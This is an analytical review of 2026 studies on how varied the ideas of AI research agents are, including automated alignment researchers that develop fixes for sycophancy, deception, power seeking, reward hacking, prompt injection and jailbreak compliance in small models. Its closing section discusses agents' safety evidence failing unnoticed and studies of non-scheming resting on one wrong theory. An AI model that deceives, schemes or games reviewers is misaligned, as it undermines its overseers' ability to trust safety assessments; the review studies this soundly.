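The low score of the AI, biology and medicine groups may have little to do with authority, since these groups had no leader. Agents with the same three specialisms discussed all 20 topics, including optimization and robotics, and "clinical" and "biological" were among the most common words in their titles. Having a biologist and a doctor in every group would make proposals on different topics cover similar subjects. That would explain why the student groups' score is 74% higher than that of these groups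 when topics are pooled, but only 25% higher within a topic.

Seniority by itself did not reduce variety. When all three agents discussed a topic as equals, groups of senior researchers scored an average of 3.02 and groups of junior researchers 2.89. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise narrows a discussion only when it comes with a hierarchy.

In the temperature test, groups with a leader scored 2.79 at a temperature of 0.3, 2.29 at 0.7 and 2.79 at 1.0. It would be surprising if a moderate temperature gave the least variety. The runs at 0.7 came from the original experiment and the others were new, so something else may have differed between the batches. The gap of 0.50 is almost as large as the 0.56 between student groups and the AI, biology and medicine groups, so differences of this size between roles are only suggestive.

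### Talking more or talking less

Chen and colleagues also claim that dense communication makes groups converge too early. They compared discussions in which everyone sees everything with the nominal group technique, in which members first write down ideas alone. The technique is meant to stop people in brainstorming groups from holding back or following early suggestions.

Writing alone did make the start of a discussion more varied. Splitting agents into changing subgroups kept them criticizing one another for longer. But the final proposals showed the opposite of what the claim predicts:

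| Agents | Everyone sees everything | Writing alone first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, PhD students | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1, AI, biology and medicine | 2.82 | 2.53 |

For the senior researchers, full visibility gave more varied proposals on all 20 topics. For the students, the difference could be chance.

Variety within a discussion doesn't guarantee variety between groups. Three agents may begin with three different ideas, but if the agents in every other group begin with the same three, the final proposals will still be alike. An agent that writes alone starts with the ideas its model produces most often, whereas one that has read the discussion may move on from them. The experiment doesn't test this possible explanation, but it does show that a livelier discussion is not enough to make groups reach different conclusions.

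### Groups of different models

If much of the repetition comes from ideas that one model generates especially often, groups of different models should produce more varied proposals. Chen and colleagues tested this with groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With student roles, the mixed groups scored 3.40, compared with 2.76 for DeepSeek-V3-only groups, and their proposals were more varied on 19 of 20 topics.

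A smaller test on five topics gave a different result. Student groups that mixed models had a Vendi score of 2.64, slightly below the student groups that used only DeepSeek, while mixed expert groups scored 34% higher than DeepSeek expert groups. The researchers suggest that student groups are already so varied that using different models adds nothing, but their larger test contradicts this. The smaller test had 25 proposals per topic instead of 50, which tends to lower a Vendi score, so it probably understates the benefit of mixing models.

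These results suggest the three models don't all favour the same research ideas. They don't show how much the models' ideas overlap, because the agents talked to each other before writing. To test this directly, researchers could give each model the same topics separately and count how many ideas appear in more than one model's list.

### Ten thousand experiments on one problem

Agents that run experiments also see results, which can lead them towards the same choices. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) followed two agents, one based on Claude Opus and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro, as they completed 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos over 27 days.

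The agents chose among six backbones (pretrained models that turn video frames into numbers), five ways of processing those numbers over time and various training settings. The settings with a fixed list of options alone allowed 108,000 combinations. In each cycle, an agent received a leaderboard of the 20 best results, a summary of which options recent experiments had used, notes on failures and instructions to keep some variety. It then proposed three to five new combinations, and a program automatically added variations on the promising ones.

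Li measured variety as the entropy of the chosen combinations, which converts to an effective number:

| Stage | Entropy | Effective number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| After about 400 experiments | 2.8 | 16 |
| After about 800 | 0.8 | 2 |
| After about 1,800 | 3.8 | 45 |

These figures must describe only recent experiments, although Li defines the entropy over all experiments so far. The first 400 experiments are half of the first 800, so the entropy over all 800 could not be below 1.4.

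The fall came when the agents settled on V-JEPA 2, a backbone designed for video. Li attributes the recovery to the instructions to keep some variety, which periodically made the agents try other options. That explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a second campaign without those instructions.

For part of the campaign, software errors caused the system to ignore the agents' choice of loss function (the measure of error used in training) and their choice of how to combine information from different frames. Experiments that differed only in an ignored setting were in effect the same, so the recorded settings overstate how varied the experiments were.

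### A shared model or shared information

Agents can converge because they run on the same model or because they have seen the same information. The 50 groups of DeepSeek agents on each topic never communicated, so the similarity between their proposals came from the topic, template and model they shared. The gain from mixing models suggests that the model accounts for part of that similarity.

The dashcam agents ran on models from different companies but saw the same leaderboard. Li compared their choices using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two agents' choices have the same distribution and about 0.69 when they have no choices in common. The divergence was 0.48 soon after the second agent became active and later fell to about 0.13, as both agents came to favour V-JEPA 2. However, 78% of the experiments had no reliable record of which agent proposed them, so the exact figures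 are uncertain.

Convergence of this kind can be sensible. V-JEPA 2 appeared in all 100 of the best experiments, and two competent researchers who saw those results would probably both have used it. By contrast, duplicates that come from a model's tendencies appear before there is any evidence that an idea is good. The dashcam agents could still have converged too early, because a leaderboard shows results only for the options they tried.

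Shared information can also make agents' ideas more varied. Nova's searches found papers that led to new ideas, and the previous section described methods that increased variety by showing a model its earlier answers and asking for something different. A leaderboard rewards agents for moving towards the current best result, whereas a list of ideas to avoid gives them a reason to try something else.

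The two causes call for different remedies. Using several companies' models can help when agents share a model's habits, but it may do little once they all follow the same leaderboard. In that case, agents could work separately for longer before sharing results, or the system could reserve some experiments for options that few agents have tried. To measure each cause, researchers could run the same project with one model and with several, each with and without shared results. If the several models' ideas stayed varied when they worked separately but converged when they shared results, sharing results would be the cause.

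## What AI agents propose when they do alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In two experiments published in 2026, researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme had teams of Claude agents, which they call automated alignment researchers, propose and test alignment methods. Both experiments used outcome-gradable problems, meaning that a program could score success. Many alignment tasks are hard to score, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out. The researchers also sorted the proposals by approach, so the experiments measured both how varied the proposals were and how well they worked.

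### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. If AI systems come to know more than people do, people will have to train them with judgements that are sometimes wrong. In the small-scale version, a weak model labels the training data and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do better than the weak one, ideally as well as if every label had been correct.

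The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen base model with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The agents never saw the correct labels. They sent the student's predictions to a server, which returned a score called performance gap recovered (PGR). EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the formula as

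$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's result after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, about 800 hours in total. Each had its own workspace, but they posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. Their best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

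This comparison favours the agents because the two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test data. Still, the winning method also scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, two datasets the agents had not used to develop it. The code score was about twice the human baseline.

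### Nine agents with and without assigned directions

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. Each agent on one team received a different research direction and decided everything else itself, while the agents on the other team received no direction. The researchers described such a direction as "very ambiguous and short" (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 454*, 2026). One was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which draws out what a model already knows without using labels. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), another suggested interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another suggested reweighting the training data.

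To track variety, Claude sorted each proposed idea into one of eleven method families: self-training, ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curricula, model internals, evolutionary methods and "other". At each step, the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' method families in bits, so the effective number of families is 2, rather than *e*, raised to the entropy. Nine agents in nine different families would have an entropy of 3.17 bits and an effective number of 9. If six of them worked on self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and the other three each worked in a different family, the entropy would be 1.45 bits and the effective number 2.7.

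The team without directions soon concentrated on a few families of methods, especially self-training. The team with directions kept its methods varied, improved faster and reached a final PGR of 0.97. Anthropic puts the undirected team's final PGR at almost triple the human baseline, which would be a little under 0.69.

The assignment created the directed team's initial variety. The agents then stayed spread out, which is more informative because they could read one another's results and were free to follow whichever approach was working best.

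The main weakness is that the study ran only one team of each kind. The researchers estimated the uncertainty in the entropy by resampling individual agents, but teammates read each other's findings, so one lucky early result could change what the whole team did. The directions may also have helped through their content, since a suggestion to use interpretability tools is a useful hint whatever an agent's teammates are doing. Giving all nine agents the same direction would show how much of the gain came from such hints and how much from variety.

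During development, the researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse than giving the agents vague directions. The pool was heavily skewed towards self-training, and further sampling and debate reduced the skew without removing it. Many ideas that sounded sensible also failed in practice, and agents committed to them wasted time they could have spent on other directions after seeing early results. The researchers tested this only in informal trials, without full-scale comparisons.

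### Several approaches worked

The agents found good methods in several families, including some directions that the researchers had expected to fail. These are five of the methods:

| What the method does | PGR |
|---|---|
| Looks for a signal of truth in the student's internal activations, then refines the student with an evolutionary search | 0.93 |
| Estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, and corrects the labels | 0.78 |
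| Keeps the examples whose labels fit how the student already groups them | 0.75 |
| Trains on the teacher's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Trusts the labels on examples that the student learns from, and softens the rest | 0.62 |

Spreading agents out makes sense when nobody knows which approaches will work. Suppose each family of methods has a 20% chance of containing an excellent one, and any agent working in that family would find it. Nine agents in nine families have an 87% chance of finding at least one. If all nine work in the same two families, the chance is 36%. But if one family is known to be best, agents sent elsewhere are mostly wasted.

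The researchers also tried one of the methods in Anthropic's training system, using Claude Sonnet 4 and data on which answers people find helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 therefore doesn't appear to have been tested in production.

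Wen and colleagues think the method failed because Claude Sonnet 4's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct the labels. They asked the model to answer only A or B, and letting it reason first might have worked better. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to rely on features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

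In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave newer agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, ten problems instead of one. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied discussions among agents.) Each problem was a known fault in a small open model. The faults included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception (stating something the model knows to be false) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training).

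For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature and wrote up published methods as step-by-step recipes. Five research agents then worked for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard, searched the web, proposed a training method and ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU. It then posted the score and the code for the others to use.

The score combined three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated *c*, the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method had closed, and then took the geometric mean over the *B* benchmarks:

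$$\text{score}=\left(c_1\,c_2\cdots c_B\right)^{1/B}$$

A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 40%, although its ordinary average is 57%. A method scores zero if there is even one benchmark it doesn't improve. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Anthropic reports that, for each of the ten failures, the agents' best method closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Each of these methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In a separate production trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released model. That agent could change only the training data, so the trial shows little about how varied its methods would have been.

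However, the agents mostly used one approach for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization. For jailbreaks, the agents combined fine-tuning on safe answers with changes to the internal signal that makes a model refuse.

These percentages count only the main training approach, so they overstate how similar the methods were. In the sycophancy run, 74% of methods also used activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activations. Across all ten failures, 63% of methods added a safeguard to preserve the model's general abilities. The figures also have no human baseline, and human researchers who had read the same survey and watched the same leaderboard might have converged too.

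Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature. This is plausible, since every agent on a team read the same recipes, but all the agents also ran on the same model, which may have led them to these approaches anyway. The researchers reran the sycophancy search without the survey and reported how the score changed, but not whether the proposals became more varied.

Some of the convergence was sensible, because the approach the agents converged on for the sycophancy problem worked much better than the obvious alternative, ordinary supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers restricted agents to supervised fine-tuning, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap, or 6.0% if the agents could use only public data. Adding one form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%, and with no restrictions the figure was 26.4%. Each figure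 comes from a single run. The agents also changed approach on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, switching from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization about halfway through, once it scored better.

### How far the searches narrowed

The paper's main text describes the variety of ideas, averaged over ten runs, as "roughly flat with a slight decline". An appendix looks at each run separately and describes most of them as collapsing onto a single mechanism.

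To measure variety, the researchers sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten families taken from the literature on that failure. They then calculated the entropy over a moving window of 41 methods and divided it by the highest possible value. The result, called evenness, is 0 if every method is in one family and 1 if the methods are spread equally over all of them. The average over the ten runs stayed near 0.5 and fell slightly.

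The average hides large differences between runs. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner name three failures on which the agents kept exploring to the end: privacy violation, hallucination and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). High evenness in these three runs can offset falls in the others in the average.

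The three exceptions can't offset a complete collapse in all seven other runs. If the overall average ends at 0.45 and the three exceptions end at 0.8, the other seven must average 0.3, which with eight families means an effective number of about 1.9. "Collapse" therefore probably means that a typical run ended with about two families in use rather than one. The 41-method window may also hide some of the narrowing, because it covers more than a quarter of a typical run, so the last windows can include methods from before the collapse.

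The paper's main text and appendix also draw different conclusions about exploration and performance. The main text concludes that how broadly agents explore does not correlate with their scores, because scores kept rising while variety stayed flat. The appendix calls the exploratory phase the productive part of a run, because the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter.

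Neither argument is convincing, because both use the best score so far, which can never fall and usually rises fastest at the start. If each method's score were a random number between 0 and 1, the best of 40 would average 0.98 and the best of 160 would average 0.99. Almost all the improvement would come from the first 40 methods, even though the search had not changed. To find out whether variety helps, researchers need to compare teams that work on the same problem but differ in variety.

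### Ideas from 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the ten failures. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and each person had up to eight hours per idea. The researchers implemented every idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. However, the human contributors couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150. The researchers see the results as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

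The results on deception show why the best and average ideas need separate comparisons. Anthropic reports that the human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best method in the main run closed 82%. But that method was only about 20% better than the best human idea.

Those two winning ideas were much alike. Both used the model's own answers as examples to train it to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The main difference was that the human proposal focused on prompts where the model gave in, while the agent's method paired true and false statements to teach the model to correct only the false ones. Experts and agents who know the same literature can evidently reach the same idea. The study compares the novelty and effectiveness of individual ideas, so it does not show whether the 30 human ideas were more varied as a set.

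### Requiring novel methods

The researchers also tested whether a filter could push the agents away from standard methods. They reran the sycophancy and power-seeking searches, and Claude Sonnet 5, with access to web search, rated how surprising each proposal was from 1 to 100. The agents could submit as many proposals as they needed, but they could train a model only if the rating was above 60.

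| | Best human idea | Best method, no filter | Best method, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, novelty score | 36 | 39 | 64 |
| Power seeking, novelty score | 41 | 42 | 66 |

Scores of 21 to 40 mean close variants or obvious combinations of published methods, so neither the human ideas nor the unfiltered methods departed far from the literature. The filtered methods scored higher largely because the filter selected for a similar rating, so the performance results are more informative.

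On the benchmarks, the filtered search did better than the original on sycophancy and about as well on power seeking. The researchers also tested the winning methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents difficult conversations and judges the responses. In Petri's tests, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the original, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the original and barely better than no training.

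Each failure had one filtered run, so luck could explain some of these differences. The filter can also miss repetition, like the novelty scores in the previous section, so five agents could pass it with the same surprising idea.

The Petri results also suggest that a team could keep a wider range of methods without losing much performance, because the method with the top benchmark score may be little better than a good method from a different family. The researchers audited methods from different points on the leaderboard for deception and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in data). On prompt injection, where lower scores are safer, a method near the bottom scored 7.8, one near the middle 2.5 and the winner 2.1. On deception, the winner did no better than the method near the middle. This evidence is tentative because the researchers tested only four methods per failure.

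### Human ideas as starting points

In another test, Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let agents choose their own direction in another 30. The guided agents received the full written proposal and had to implement it faithfully before changing it, but could abandon it if another approach clearly performed better. Both groups performed about equally well.

This suggests that the agents could choose a starting point about as well as the human contributors. It doesn't test whether variety helps, because all five agents on a guided team started from the same idea. The researchers also point out that it doesn't show human ideas are useless, because both groups read the same survey of published human research.

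A smaller experiment on jailbreaks did vary the starting points within a team. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea that all five agents shared, and seven received a different idea for each agent. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and measured entropy over windows of eleven methods.

Different ideas made the early search wider. Entropy was 1.9 bits with five ideas and 1.5 bits with one shared idea, or 3.7 and 2.8 effective families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 effective families, which is roughly the entropy of an eleven-method window in which ten methods come from one family. Scores were similar throughout. The teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

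### Why assigned directions helped in only one study

The experiments that assigned a different direction to each agent differed in almost every other respect:

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision | Jailbreaks |
| Agents per team | Nine, Claude Opus 4.6 | Five, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| What each agent received | A short, vague direction | A complete written method |
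| Literature survey before starting | None described | Shared by the whole team |
| Shared results | Forum and code | Forum, code and leaderboard |
| Teams with different directions | One | Seven |
| Effect on variety | Lasted | Gone after about 20 methods |
| Effect on score | Faster and higher gains | No clear effect |

The results are consistent. After about 20 methods, or four per agent, the jailbreak teams with five different ideas were as narrow as the others, so their scores can't show whether lasting variety would have helped. In the April experiment, the directions kept the agents' work varied, and the directed team did better. What needs explaining is why the variety lasted only in the April experiment.

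One possible reason is how specific the directions were. A vague direction leaves an agent many ideas to try, so it can keep working on that direction after a failed experiment. The August agents received complete methods, and their instructions allowed them to drop a method that performed worse than another. The April development trials fit this explanation, because vague directions worked better in them than ready-made ideas. But Claude wrote the April ideas and people wrote the August ones, and nobody has given the August agents vague directions.

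The literature survey may also have made the August agents' proposals more alike, since its recipes gave every agent the same well-documented options. This too is untested, because only scores were reported for the run without the survey.

Both studies had a forum, so shared results alone can't explain the difference. The August leaderboard may have influenced agents more, because each agent consulted it in a fresh session before every proposal. The dashcam agents in the previous section also converged while reading a common leaderboard. But agents can settle into separate habits without sharing results. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight independent agents settled into five groups of ideas and stayed there.

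Stopping agents from seeing each other's results could also slow their progress. On sycophancy, agents closed 23.3% of the gap with the forum and leaderboard and 17.1% without them. But there was only one run of each kind, and repeated runs differed from each other by more than this, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The researchers did not report whether the isolated agents' proposals were more varied.

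Whether varied ideas help may depend mostly on the problem. Several very different methods worked well for weak-to-strong supervision, so a team that explored only self-training missed good options. Jailbreaks may have one clearly better approach, in which case agents should converge on it wherever they start. In financial research, *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) found that runs with less similar ideas in each round tended to score higher. To test whether the problem matters most, researchers would need to give the same agents both weak-to-strong supervision and jailbreaks under the same rules.

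Such a test could borrow its design from *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares otherwise identical agents under three conditions. Some know only their research area, some have an assigned topic, and some have an assigned topic and can read other agents' proposals. Using this design on both alignment problems would help separate the effects of the task, the directions and the shared results.

The April result could also be due to chance, because it compares only one team with directions and one without. Running seven of each, as in the jailbreak experiment, would cost roughly $250,000, at about $18,000 per team.

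## Whether AI-led alignment research needs a wider range of ideas

The worry that AI agents will search too narrowly for alignment methods combines four claims:

1. Agents built on the same or similar models propose a narrow range of ideas.
2. Some of the approaches that alignment needs lie outside that range.
3. Adding agents adds effort faster than it adds ideas.
4. Results from experiments won't widen the search enough to make up for this.

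If all four are true, a company could run thousands of agents and still miss an approach that a more varied group would have tried. The worry depends on all four. For example, a narrow search does little harm if the agents can already come up with every idea that alignment requires.

### How narrow the range is

The most direct evidence is for the claim that agents propose a narrow range of ideas. When one agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, only about 5% were distinct, and Anthropic's alignment agents often settled on a few families of methods. Agents that run their own experiments may also favour feasible ideas over original ones. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), the idea-generating stages of such systems produced the most feasible ideas of any method tested, but one of these systems, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, also produced the least original ideas.

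The range of models' ideas looks narrower when researchers sort the ideas more finely. *IdeaTaste* compares more than 90,000 proposals from six models with papers that researchers in four areas published in 2026. The models saw only literature from 2025 or earlier. Taken together, their proposals could cite as widely as the human researchers did, and they took up the same tasks and methods. But they rarely included the concrete approaches that people later pursued. This doesn't show that the proposals were repetitive, because a varied set could also miss those approaches.

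Training can also widen a model's range. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) sorts proposals into seven research paradigms. After training, the variety of a small Qwen model's proposals rose from the equivalent of about 5.2 equally common paradigms to 6.6. About half of that gain depended on swapping unfamiliar actions into the model's early exploration. This measure can't detect duplicates within a paradigm, but the result suggests that a narrow range is not a fixed property of language models.

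### Whether the missing approaches matter

Nobody can list the approaches that alignment needs, so researchers can only test indirectly whether there are some that the agents can't come up with. The agents do seem able to find good methods for known faults in small models, since their best methods beat every human idea in Anthropic's August experiment. However, there was already research on those faults to draw on, which may not be true of newer problems.

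*IdeaTaste* has evidence on both sides. Experts rated the AI proposals below the 2026 papers without knowing which were which, and the gap was largest for expected success. The models also rarely reached the papers' concrete approaches, so people seem to pursue promising plans that models miss. But the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, and the researchers conclude that these were weaker directions rather than opportunities people had overlooked. Pushing agents away from familiar ideas could therefore produce more bad ideas along with any good ones.

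These ratings are forecasts by people who know the current field, and they may underrate an unusual idea that later turns out to work. Aligning very advanced AI may also require solutions that human researchers would not think of. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that such solutions may depend on arguments people can't follow. If so, adding human ideas would not be enough to find them.

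### More agents on the same ideas

Having agents try different ideas matters more when good ideas are rare. If each idea has only a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, nine agents trying nine different ideas have a 37% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.95⁹). If the nine agents try only two ideas between them, the chance is about 10%.

Adding agents helps if they bring new ideas, but a limited set of ideas caps the gain. The table compares agents that each have a different idea with agents that each pick uniformly at random from the same 30 ideas.

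| Agents | Chance of success, all ideas different | Distinct ideas from a stock of 30 | Chance of success with that stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 37% | about 8 | 33% |
| 90 | 99% | about 29 | 77% |
| 900 | almost 100% | 30 | 79% |

Nine agents lose little by drawing on the same 30 ideas. Going from 90 agents to 900 adds only two percentage points, because 90 agents already try nearly all of them. A narrow range of ideas therefore matters most for the very large teams that AI companies could eventually run.

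Studies of agents that discuss ideas differ on how much adding agents helps. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that more agents, longer discussions and more varied personas each increased the diversity of ideas. In Chen and colleagues' tests, going from three agents to seven raised variety by only about 7%. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, reports that one simulated research community worked best with eight members, and that critique and revision often bring diminishing returns after three rounds. These results fit the claim that effort grows faster than the number of new ideas, but they cover only small groups and don't show how many new ideas a hundredth agent would add.

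The simple calculation also assumes that the first attempt at an idea shows whether it works, but an agent may implement a good idea badly. Suppose an idea has a 5% chance of being sound, and each attempt at a sound idea has a 20% chance of showing that it works. Nine agents trying nine different ideas then have an 8.6% chance of success. If five agents work on one idea and four on another, the chance is 6.2%. Trying nine ideas is still better, but it is now less than one and a half times as likely to succeed as trying two, down from almost four times.

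Concentrating on fewer ideas can be better if agents build on one another's work. If a sound idea succeeds only after four agents have improved it in turn, nine agents working on nine separate ideas will find nothing, while nine agents split between two ideas still have their 10% chance of success. The number of ideas a team should pursue therefore depends on how much refinement those ideas need.

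### Whether varied searches get better results

A more direct test is to check whether agents that try more varied approaches do better research. In *FML-bench* (2026, first released in October 2025), Zou, Lam and colleagues gave three agents eight machine-learning problems, such as protecting a model from poisoned training data. The agents started from the code for a standard method and had 100 steps to improve it. The researchers embedded each version of the code and measured diversity as the average distance of the embeddings from their centre.

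More varied runs tended to score better on five of the eight problems. The correlation was 0.84 for continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks without forgetting old ones, and 0.63 for learning from few examples. For some of the five, the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Each correlation is based on only 15 runs, three for each of five combinations of agent and model.

Claude Code may also have created part of the link between diversity and better results. It stopped after an average of 7% of its steps, and it had by far the lowest diversity and mostly weak results. An agent that stops early has less time to try different approaches and find improvements, so low diversity and weak results would occur together even if diversity had no effect. The link also doesn't fit what happened when the AI Scientist switched models. Its code was less varied with Gemini 2.5 Pro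 than with GPT-5, but it had the best result on four problems with Gemini and on only one with GPT-5.

In May 2026, the same group published a larger study under the same name and found no significant link between diversity and final score. Zou and colleagues ran six agents three times each on 18 problems, or 324 runs in total. Every agent used GPT-5.4 and the same tools for editing code and running experiments, so the agents differed mainly in how they searched. The number of distinct kinds of solution per step had a rank correlation of 0.012 with the final score, and the first paper's measure of diversity had a correlation of 0.094. Both could be due to chance.

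This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the second study combined all 18 problems in one calculation. Every agent's average improvement was at least 0.79 on the study's scale for a problem about making models forget data, but at most 0.06 for one about detecting unfamiliar inputs. A run's rank therefore depends heavily on which problem it attempted, which can hide a link between variety and success within each problem. Calculating the correlation separately for each problem, as the first paper did, would make the comparison fairer.

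The May study shows that variety alone is not enough. OpenEvolve, which tries many variations and keeps the promising ones, explored the most distinct kinds of solution but stayed closest to the starting code, and it came fourth of six. Better performance was weakly associated with moving further from the starting code and with exploring fewer directions. The results also suggest that refining one solution can compete with a much broader search. The simplest agent, Autoresearch, keeps a change only if it improves the score, and it averaged 0.192. The best agent, which explores a branching tree of alternatives, averaged 0.193.

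Both papers are observational, so neither can show that variety causes success. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* notes that a 2025 study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues at Meta found that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts its performance on MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions. Audran-Reiss and colleagues also changed diversity experimentally, and agents with more varied ideas performed better. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation, which might arise simply because capable agents have more ideas. But the competitions are all scored automatically, and the study varied ideas within an agent's own search, not across a team.

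### What experimental results can correct

An agent can widen its search when experimental results show that its current approach has stopped working. Zou and colleagues built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, on this principle. It refines one solution until the score stops improving for a set number of steps, then branches out from several of its best earlier attempts. It averaged 0.208, slightly ahead of the two leading agents. They tested it on the same 18 problems that had given them the idea, so it still needs testing on new ones.

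The researchers attribute this to differences in how often small changes help on each problem. When they split the problems on that basis, Autoresearch ranked first where improvements were common and sixth where they were rare. AdaptiveSearch ranked in the top two in both groups. A team may therefore not need to decide in advance how widely to search, as long as it can tell when progress has stalled.

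Models are also getting better at choosing experiments, a skill that *TasteVal* (2026) measures against human experts. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. This is evidence against the claim that results won't redirect agents enough, at least after someone has set the task.

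Skill at running experiments may not make a model good at choosing what to study. Hall and Myers compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist, and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This is only suggestive evidence for alignment research, which is some distance from political science.

Revising ideas without any results to go on doesn't reliably widen a search either. Terwiesch and colleagues built an agent that repeatedly revised product ideas to make them bolder. They expected more variety, but the ideas became much more alike, with a diversity score of 0.575. When people chose the problem and the AI proposed the solution, the score was 0.739. Having people choose the problem seems to have kept the ideas more varied than asking the model for bolder ones did.

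### Problems without a reliable score

Experimental feedback works best on problems whose outcomes can be graded. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls these "number-go-up tasks" and gives resistance to jailbreaks as an example. People still have to choose which numbers are worth raising. Some questions are also hard to reduce to a number, such as whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models.

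A narrow search can still succeed on a problem with a good scoring metric. In Anthropic's April experiment, the team without assigned directions soon narrowed to a few families of methods, yet its final score was almost three times the human baseline. If such a search fails, researchers can see this from the score and redirect the agents. They will have lost time, which could still be serious if AI capabilities are advancing quickly.

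Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned with failures that nobody notices. They consider a plan in which AI agents gather evidence that the next model is safe, and researchers combine it into an overall estimate of the risk. They argue that this could go wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, because some of the tasks involve judgements that people systematically get wrong. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers may then favour mistakes that the reviewers miss.

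Similar agents make this worse because they may make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal). All ten may depend on the same theory of how models behave, even though they look like separate reasons for confidence. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten studies has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If there is also a 10% chance that the studies share a false assumption that makes all of them miss the fault, that figure rises to about 10%. Someone who treated the studies as independent would be far too confident in their combined result, even after reading each one carefully.

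In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. They also say that judging whether a body of research is broad enough is one of the tasks that are hard to supervise. So people may not notice when the agents' work has become too narrow.

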